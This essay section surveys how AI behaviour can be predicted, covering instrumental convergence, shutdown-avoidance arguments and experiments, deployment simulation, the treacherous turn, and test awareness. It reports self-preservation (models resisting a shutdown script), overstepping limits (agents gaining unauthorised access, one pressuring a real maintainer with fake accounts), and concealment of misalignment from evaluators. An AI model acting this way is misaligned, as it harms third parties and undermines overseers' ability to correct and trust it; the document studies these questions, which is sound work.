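Proofs are much more practical for the ordinary software around a network. Engineers could prove that a payment program never releases money without a valid signature from the owner, whatever request the network sends. This proof would hold even though nobody can foresee the network's actions, and it would require no knowledge of the weights. It would not rule out the network persuading the owner to sign.

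## Predicting from means that serve almost any aim

A baker can't tell whether his accountant cares about lowering his tax bill, avoiding audits or earning her fee. He can still expect her to ask for his receipts, and to object if he cancels her contract halfway through the return, because she needs both for any of these aims. If the same reasoning works for AI systems, someone could predict part of a system's behaviour without knowing its aim.

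### Bostrom's three routes

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. One relies on its designers' competence. If they can build a system that stably pursues the goal they chose, anyone who knows that goal can predict that the system will pursue it, even before the system exists. Another relies on inheritance. A digital copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancements could easily corrupt them.

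Neither route helps much with current models. Their developers can't be sure which aims training has produced, and a network that learned from human writing isn't a copy of anyone's mind.

Bostrom's remaining way of predicting behaviour relies on reasons that many aims share. He thinks almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. Still, under his instrumental convergence thesis, certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He expects this kind of prediction to become more useful as systems become more intelligent, because they will be better at recognising which means help them achieve their goals.

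### What nearly every aim seems to need

Steve Omohundro (2007) had already listed such means in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, make their goals precise, protect those goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

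Systems tend to make their goals precise because those goals can conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing system that people also want to play checkers. The system has to decide how much each game matters, and it can do so with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. Most people have a reason to fill in their tax returns, because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would call that reason a drive. His own list of means that serve almost any aim has five items, and he gives exceptions to each.

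| Means | Why it helps with many aims | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its aim | Other copies can do the work |
| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will pursue its present aim | Changing a goal would make its promises credible to others |
| Becoming more intelligent | It will make better decisions | It has reliable advice, or thinking costs too much |
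| Better technology | It gets more results from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use the technology costs more than it saves |
| More resources | It can build or compute more | It cannot use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

Even a system with a modest goal can have a reason to gather resources. Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the system can get resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

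### The argument that a system will avoid shutdown

Self-Aware Systems describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its programmer has built in no kind of self-protection, but a robot that someone has unplugged plays no chess, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. In general form, the argument has six steps:

1. The system has an aim that depends on what happens in the future.
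2. In many situations, it is more likely to achieve this aim if it keeps running.
3. So it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
4. It is capable enough to recognise this reason, and it has some way of avoiding shutdown.
5. It has no stronger reason to allow shutdown.
6. So it will try to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usual versions of the argument go from a reason to a prediction without defending anything like step 5. A system may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. If so, staying on against their instructions helps with some of its goals and harms another, and predicting what it will do requires knowing how much weight each goal has. Thorstad adds that, to support fears of a catastrophe, the argument has to work in situations where the system would cause one by staying on, and a catastrophe would badly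 set back many goals.

A defender can reply that step 5 is a reasonable starting assumption about a system whose aims nobody knows. If its designers could be sure that it gave enough weight to people's wishes, they could predict its behaviour by Bostrom's first route and would not need this argument.

Thornley (2024) supports the argument in *The shutdown problem* with theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thorstad explains that one of these conditions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He thinks a request to shut down changes the situation, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes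 will care whether it has ignored them. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The comparison holds only if the system cares about harm or about people's wishes, and whether it does is again a question about its aims.

### Counting aims at a fork in the road

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed mathematically the idea that most aims favour the same means. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward that depends on the state. A policy determines what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They asked how many different ways of assigning rewards to states would make a given action optimal.

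Suppose a system has reached a fork. The left branch leads only to the end state *S*, in which the system is permanently off. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the system can go to *A*, *B* or *C* and stay there. Its goal concerns only which end state it reaches.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four end states from best to worst. *S* comes first in six of them, so turning left is best for those six and turning right for the other 18. If every ranking is equally likely, turning right is best with probability three quarters. With *n* end states on the right and one on the left, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99.

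Swapping states gives the same answer. If a ranking puts *S* first, exchanging *S* and *A* produces a ranking that puts *A* first and so favours the right branch. Exchanging *S* with *B* or with *C* produces two more rankings that favour that branch. Every ranking that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues' theorem extends this swapping argument to much larger and messier environments. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available in one direction include a copy of those available in the other, then however rewards are assigned to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the direction with more outcomes as favour the other. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends the game at once, while one who avoids it can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most ways of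 assigning rewards, even though most of these look nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do, and that its goal is to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. If only the next state counted for the system at the fork, it would compare *S* with the junction, and each would be better under half of the rankings.

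Counting rearrangements also treats them all as equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others. If designers who wanted a system off could make it rank *S* first nine times out of ten, the right branch would be best only one time in ten, however many end states it led to. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

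Keeping options open isn't always best, even under these assumptions. In another of the paper's examples, one action gives access to three end states, and a more direct one gives access to only two of them. The direct action is best for two thirds of randomly drawn rewards, because for those the other action would be a detour.

### Gallow's different draw

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random, but he allows it to care about everything that happens, including what it does along the way. A system that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize more computers. Gallow proves that in a single choice between any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

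He does find three tendencies. First, a system with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. To see why, suppose its desire for each possible outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The expected value of an act is then a weighted average of these draws, and its standard deviation is

σ × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the outcomes. For an act with one certain outcome, this is σ. For an act with four equally likely outcomes it is σ/2, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. When there are several acts to choose from, the ones whose values vary more are more often the best, and also more often the worst.

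Gallow next describes a tendency to preserve desires. Suppose a system will choose between two prizes, but could first change its desires so that it would certainly take prize *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can take whichever prize it likes better. Keeping its desires therefore allows two possible outcomes and changing them allows one, so if all three are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

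For a similar reason, such a system tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later, as in the fork, where the right branch leads to a further choice. But the figure of three quarters depends on counting shutdown as one outcome. If the system could choose to be switched off now, tonight or after a farewell message, and it ranked all six outcomes at random, each branch would contain the top-ranked outcome half the time.

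Gallow also argues that a preference for later choices is not a preference for survival. Suppose a system can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. More of its possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so random desires will usually favour playing. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that the thesis at best weakly supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

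Gallow's result depends heavily on what counts as a random aim. If a system assigns an unrelated value to every complete history of the world, it may value one history highly and give a very low value to another that differs only in the position of a pebble. Aims such as curing a disease or making money are different, because many histories satisfy them and extra resources make more of those histories reachable. Someone who expects AI systems to have aims of this kind can accept his proofs and still expect the systems to seek resources. But that expectation depends on knowing something about the aims, so it does not hold for all possible aims.

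Gallow also objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing, a point that doesn't depend on how the aims are sampled. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, a system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve its own intelligence. Some people reply that a superintelligence would lose little by acquiring resources. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the system wants. His answer is fair if the system's desires are completely unknown, but for a system with an ordinary long-term project, greater ability would presumably make many useful things easier to get.

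### Trained systems are not random draws

Developers select AI systems for doing particular tasks well, so the systems' aims are unlikely to be spread evenly over all possible aims. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for this in 2023. As Thorstad describes their model, training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, but every reward consistent with that behaviour remains equally likely. They could then apply the swapping argument again to a new situation and conclude that the agent would probably avoid shutdown.

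Thorstad objects that training also affects behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake it has never seen. He accepts that developers might make systems safer by including more shutdown requests in training. How far good behaviour carries over is an empirical question, and KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that even excellent training can leave unexpected weaknesses.

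Another objection is that a program's aim may not extend to the outside world. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search, so more computing power would never lead it to interfere with its power supply. This is convincing for a program like Deep Blue, but less so for current language models that write files and run commands on a computer, because the program that would shut them down may be one of the files they can edit.

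Such a system could still be indifferent to distant results, and then the first step of the shutdown argument would fail. But developers want systems that finish long projects, and a system that reliably does so must steer towards results some way off, though it need not care about anything after the project ends.

Designers can also try to counteract the tendency directly. Thorstad discusses work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button lengthened the game. The reward encouraged the agents to choose at random between shorter and longer games while collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had, and they learned to do this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that these agents often collect fewer coins than agents that always press the button, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. The loss arises because more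 time helps agents collect coins, which supports the second step of the shutdown argument.

### Experiments with a shutdown script

The best-known experimental evidence comes from Palisade Research. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its earlier account, introduces the experiment by citing researchers' decades-long prediction that more intelligent systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models.

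Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command after each one to get the next. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

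An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate of interference with shutdown to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4 reached this figure, up from 93% before the researchers made the wording stricter.

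Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that unclear instructions explained most of this. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything except immediately running the command as a failure to comply. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 trials without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when told to allow it. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied every time, even when told that its machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. With the same instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in every trial.

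The team also changed the setup so that shutdown came only after the model had finished its task. Under the original instructions, all three models then complied every time. This is strong evidence that the resistance did not come from a general wish to survive.

It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which does not require such a wish. The thesis predicts that a system will have a reason to avoid shutdown when shutdown would interfere with its aim, but not once it has achieved the aim. The models behaved this way. Clear instructions then gave them a stronger reason to comply, so the fifth step of the argument failed. The models would have behaved the same way if they had misjudged which instruction the user cared about more, and the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

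Palisade accepts that survival behaviour and unclear instructions may both play a part but says they "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such experiments do not yet distinguish self-preservation from confusion about instructions or from the effects of training that rewards finishing tasks.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) raise another possibility, that models sometimes behave badly because they recognise a test and produce what safety researchers would find interesting. They studied models that act differently when they think they are being monitored, not models facing shutdown. Even when told that their users were real, the models judged between 15% and 55% of the time that they were in a test. If that also happens in shutdown experiments,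 those experiments may be a poor guide to what models do when they believe the threat is real.

Thorstad adds that staying on would not have done serious harm in any of the trials, and that most of the 13 models showed little sign of widespread resistance once they had clear instructions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiments tested only shutdown, so they provide no evidence about whether models seek resources or protect their goals.

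### A kind of conduct, without a date or a method

Instrumental convergence gives reason to expect that a system pursuing distant results will tend to resist shutdown or seek resources if being shut down or lacking resources would hinder it, unless something else matters more to it. A predictor can use this without knowing the system's aim, for example by testing whether the system can edit its own shutdown script before giving it a long task.

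She cannot predict from the thesis when such conduct will occur or what form it will take. A system might accept shutdown for years because it never has both a reason and an opportunity to resist. Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence might pursue these means in clever and counterintuitive ways, perhaps using physical phenomena that nobody has discovered. She might, for example, guard the shutdown script but overlook a persuasive message from the system to the person who runs it.

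The strength of the tendency is just as uncertain, because it depends on the system's other reasons. On the same task, Grok 4 resisted in 2% to 97% of trials, depending on its instructions. We also learn little about a system's particular aim from seeing it resist, because so many different aims would lead to resistance.

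## Predicting from how a system has behaved so far

Over ten years, the baker has seen what his accountant claimed on each return and how it turned out, and he expects the next return to be much like the others. Evaluators can collect a far longer record of an AI system's behaviour, because they can run it thousands or millions of times before anyone relies on it. But they mostly want forecasts for cases the record doesn't cover, such as new tasks or a more capable successor.

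### Two models that fit the same record

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out mathematically how much a system's past decisions and their consequences reveal about what it will do in a new situation. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of the world and always picks the decision this model rates best. An observer can't see the model, and can only work out which models are consistent with the record and what each would lead the system to do in the new situation.

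A system is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision because no model that fits the system's past behaviour makes that decision the best choice. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Nobody can observe a patient's type, only whether his blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1.

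| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

B works for three types out of five and A for two, so B is better on average. Suppose a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Types 1 and 4 are already at that level, so the record covers them, but nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1.

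Under one possible internal model, types 3 and 5 would then recover only on B, and type 2 would recover on neither treatment. B would work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so the system would prescribe B. Under another, types 2, 3 and 5 would all recover only on A. A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the system would prescribe A. Both models fit the record perfectly, so the observer cannot tell which one the system has.

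A short calculation shows when the record would be enough. Let *b* be the share of all patients who are at level 1 anyway and recover on B, let *a* be the same share for A, and let *u* be the share who are not normally at level 1. In the worst case for B, everyone in this last group would recover on A and nobody on B. B's lead over A is therefore at least

*b* − *a* − *u*.

In the example this is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. B might be the worse treatment, so the observer can't rule out that the system will prescribe A. The same calculation for A gives −0.8, so she can't rule out B either. Suppose instead that 90% of patients were already at level 1, and that 60% of all patients were at that level and recovered on B, against 30% for A. B's lead would then be at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and she could be certain that the system would prescribe B. The record is more useful for predicting behaviour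 in a new situation when that situation already occurs often in it.

In this example the observer at least knows what will change. Bellot and colleagues also consider an unspecified distribution shift, where she knows only that something about blood pressure will be different. They prove that she then can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Partial knowledge helps a little. If she knows that 90% of the new patients will be at level 1, compared with 40% before, B's guaranteed lead among those patients rises from −1, the lowest possible value, to about −0.55. Records from several different settings can narrow the range further.

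### What the theorems assume

These results depend on assumptions that make the observer's task easier. The system has a consistent model of causes and effects and always acts on it. In the familiar setting, its beliefs about the effects of every decision are exactly right. The observer has seen the results of every available decision, and she knows what the system is trying to achieve because recovery is one of the things she measures.

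Bellot and colleagues show that some of these assumptions can be relaxed, but the guarantees become weaker. If the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong, B's guaranteed lead in the first example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system is pursuing its own notion of health, and at least 90% of patients who really recover also count as healthy by that notion, the lead is only guaranteed to be above −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's aim relates to what she measures, the figure drops to −1 and she can infer nothing about its choice from the record. Evaluators of trained networks are somewhere between these last two cases, since they know the training score but can't be sure what aim it produced.

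The proofs hold however intelligent the observer is, so a superintelligence with the same record and no other information could not tell the two medical models apart either.

However, the theorems are about certainty. They cover every internal model that fits the system's record, however contrived, and don't assign probabilities to these models. An observer who knows how similar systems have behaved in new settings may still be able to make good statistical forecasts.

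### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested one way of making such forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and a model already in use, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation short after one of the user's messages. An unreleased model wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for real use, and after the release they graded real replies in the same way.

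The July 2026 study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before they looked at the real rates, although they had changed part of their method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The simplest test was whether the method could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common and which less. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The comparison method, which uses prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, was correct 54% of the time. These figures cover only the categories for which the comparison method exists, all of them kinds of forbidden content. Across all categories, the new method was correct 84% of the time.

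Its forecasts of the rates themselves were less reliable. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

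Without testing a new model, anyone can forecast that it will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate hardly moved. It is still useful, because the baseline can never predict a change. The researchers also found that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

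Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without a company's private data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

Simulation is harder when a model works with files and programs, because its next step depends on what those programs return. Letting an untested model use the live systems could cause the harm the evaluators want to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the programs' responses, giving it a copy of the original code and examples of past responses. A model used to distinguish the results from real records did no better than chance.

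### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model fails once in 10 million conversations on average, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing the failure. If the released model has a billion conversations, it will fail about 100 times. Even when a million simulated conversations show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level.

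Evaluators therefore want a way to produce examples of rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. The examples also need to be representative. An evaluator can easily get a model to swear by telling it to, but this doesn't show when or how it would swear unprompted.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared methods for doing this. To get the true answers, they first drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a very small language model. They then looked for simple behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character, with probabilities from one in ten down to one in 100,000. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute but produced unrepresentative examples, and using more compute hardly helped. Further training on genuine examples worked better, but finding enough of them took nearly as much sampling as the method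 was meant to save. No method was accurate while using little compute, even on behaviours a computer can recognise by matching text.

Finding rare misconduct in existing records is hard too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, led it to three of the incidents and missed the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious.

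That is less than one incident in 100 million transcripts, but the average is a poor guide to future behaviour. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for the company to examine them more closely. Predicting how often a system will do something similar requires knowing how often it will be in that kind of situation.

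### Forecasting from the training data

Researchers can also forecast a model's behaviour before training it, when it has no record of its own. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples share one narrow flaw, such as bad business advice, the model sometimes misbehaves in many unrelated ways. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues asked forecasters to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given set of examples would make a given failure, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common.

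They built more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 sets of examples and 16 kinds of failure. To imitate forecasting a stronger model from weaker ones, they reserved the five most capable models for the final test, along with some of the training sets. Each score below is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure became more common than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

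| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that would receive the training | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, simply asked for a forecast | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on past cases | 0.68 |
| The researchers' combined method | 0.80 |

In the combined method, one AI model reads the training examples and writes a report. Another uses the report to rate how strongly the examples push towards each failure, and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the failure was in other cases and how prone the model was to it before training. The breadth rating contributed most to the predictions. The method also beat a forecaster that was given the behaviour of weaker models after training on the same examples.

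A method that scores 0.80 is still far from reliable. It classified about 70% of cases correctly on a test set in which half the cases went wrong. The training sets had only 1,000 examples each, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Using the method to remove harmful examples from training data usually improved models' results on those questions, but it was unclear whether the models also behaved better in long conversations.

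### From the next model to a far more capable one

These experiments tested forecasts of models that were only somewhat better than the ones before them. Users bring new kinds of work to a much more capable system, and old conversations may contain nothing like it. For example, people didn't ask chatbots in 2023 to run a company's computer network for a month. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Someone predicting behaviour after such a jump knows that the tasks will change but not how. This is close to a wholly unspecified shift, where the record of past behaviour rules out nothing.

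The record is also little help in predicting whether the system would do things it has never been able to do. If the baker's accountant has never had access to his bank account, ten years without a theft are weak evidence about what she would do with the password. Similarly, a model that was too weak to break into a computer has not shown that it would refrain if it were strong enough to do it.

In the fine-tuning study, the leading AI models used as forecasters were more capable than any of the models under test. The developers of a superintelligence would have to forecast a system more capable than the forecaster. They would also need graders that recognise misconduct, and a sufficiently capable system could do harm in ways that a weaker grader doesn't understand. Graders now often rely on the notes a model writes as it reasons. Williams and colleagues expect this to become less dependable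 if future models reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions.

A newer model may also behave worse than the one before it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Developers can reduce the problem by raising capability in small steps and checking their forecasts after each one, but this doesn't help if the behaviour changes only once the system is too capable for people to correct.

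### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's name for such a change is the treacherous turn. The argument for taking it seriously runs as follows:

1. A well-meaning system behaves well while it is weak, because good results are what it aims for.
2. An ill-meaning system that misbehaves while it is weak will probably fail, and people will then retrain it or switch it off.
3. If it understands this and cares about distant results, it has a reason to behave well until it can succeed.
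4. So people should expect good behaviour from a weak system in either case.
5. So its good behaviour gives them little or no evidence about which kind it is.

The third step applies instrumental convergence, since avoiding retraining would help a system achieve almost any long-term aim. A system is "ill-meaning" here if its aim conflicts with what people want, even without malice.

Bayes' rule makes the last step exact. Let *I* mean that the system is ill-meaning, *W* that it is well-meaning, and *G* that it has a good record. Then

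*P*(*I* | *G*) / *P*(*W* | *G*) = [*P*(*I*) / *P*(*W*)] × [*P*(*G* | *I*) / *P*(*G* | *W*)].

If an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the system is ill-meaning, the odds are 1 to 9. If ill-meaning and well-meaning systems each have a 95% probability of producing the good record, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the record leaves the odds at 1 to 9. Thousands of further tests won't change the odds either, as long as both kinds of system are equally likely to pass.

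The good record isn't evidence of treachery either. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the system was treacherous before seeing the record should still think so afterwards. The argument shows that a good record is worthless as evidence under certain conditions, but it gives no reason to think that ill-meaning systems are common.

### How patient would the system have to be?

Critics can reply that real systems are seldom so consistent, and that even a small difference in how well-meaning and ill-meaning systems behave adds up quickly over repeated tests. Suppose that a well-meaning system never misbehaves in a test, while an ill-meaning one misbehaves in 1% of tests, independently each time. After 100 clean tests, the evaluator's probability that the system is ill-meaning falls from 10% to about 4%. After 500, it is below 0.1%.

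There is some evidence for this reply. Anthropic (2026) described misconduct that its researchers found by deliberately looking for it in simulations with models from six companies. It also mentions a real case. After a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. A system that was waiting for a chance to pursue its own aims would hardly have drawn attention to itself over a piece of rejected code. Current models are also inconsistent on the simple puzzles in Humanity's First Exam, and keeping up a pretence through millions of conversations is presumably much harder.

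But catching careless systems doesn't rule out patient ones. Suppose that one in five ill-meaning systems would never slip. The evaluator's probability then can't fall below about 2%, however many clean tests she runs, because

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022.

After enough tests, almost all the remaining probability is on the patient kind. Developers could make this worse by retraining a model every time they catch it misbehaving, which Chen and colleagues warn may teach it to hide its misalignment instead of abandoning it. A more capable system would probably also slip less often, so the reply is strongest for less capable systems, which people have the least reason to fear.

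Slips are also hard to interpret. As in the shutdown experiments, a model may have been confused about its instructions. If an ill-meaning system slips in 1% of tests and a well-meaning but confused one in 0.5%, a single slip only doubles the odds that the system is ill-meaning. An evaluator who began with a probability of 10% would raise it to about 18%. The behaviour is hard to measure, too. When Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in different reasonable ways, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

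### Telling a test from a real opportunity

A system that waits for an opportunity to do harm would have to recognise which opportunities are real. If it couldn't, it would either act on a fake one in a test or pass up every real one and do no harm.

Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own conversations and decide whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The model doesn't always mention this while working. In two groups of tests designed to detect misalignment, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

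Replaying real conversations largely removes this problem. On the researchers' three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. However, ordinary conversations rarely include a chance to gain control of anything important, so a patient system would lose nothing by behaving well in them, even if it believed they were real. Evaluators have to stage a serious opportunity to find out what the system would do with one, and a staged opportunity is much harder to make convincing than a replayed conversation.

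### What a model says and what it does

The baker could ask his accountant whether she would ever claim an expense without a receipt. Evaluators can ask a language model similar questions, and an incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's answers with its behaviour.

AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. AISI ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure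 its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation.

An honest mistake of this kind should disappear once the model has better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools that couldn't reach the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked as often as before. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between their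 answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not check this without details of the training. They also found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Such arguments could mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

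A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better in the replays. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use than it first appears.

Unlike the patient system in the treacherous turn argument, Mythos 5 misbehaved during an evaluation, where people were likely to notice. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual if it thinks evaluators are judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks the people around it are simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Such misconduct is hard to dismiss as play-acting, because Mythos 5 was wrong about which people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

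## The argument for an intelligence explosion

A record of past behaviour is most useful when each new system is only a little more capable than the last. The argument for an intelligence explosion gives a reason to expect much faster change. AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, each improvement would make them better at it, and years of progress would happen within months or less.

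### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

I. J. Good (1962) had the idea before he wrote his better-known essay. He supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one that matched a baby, and then, at slightly higher cost, one that matched a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one. Good thought an explosive development in science would follow.

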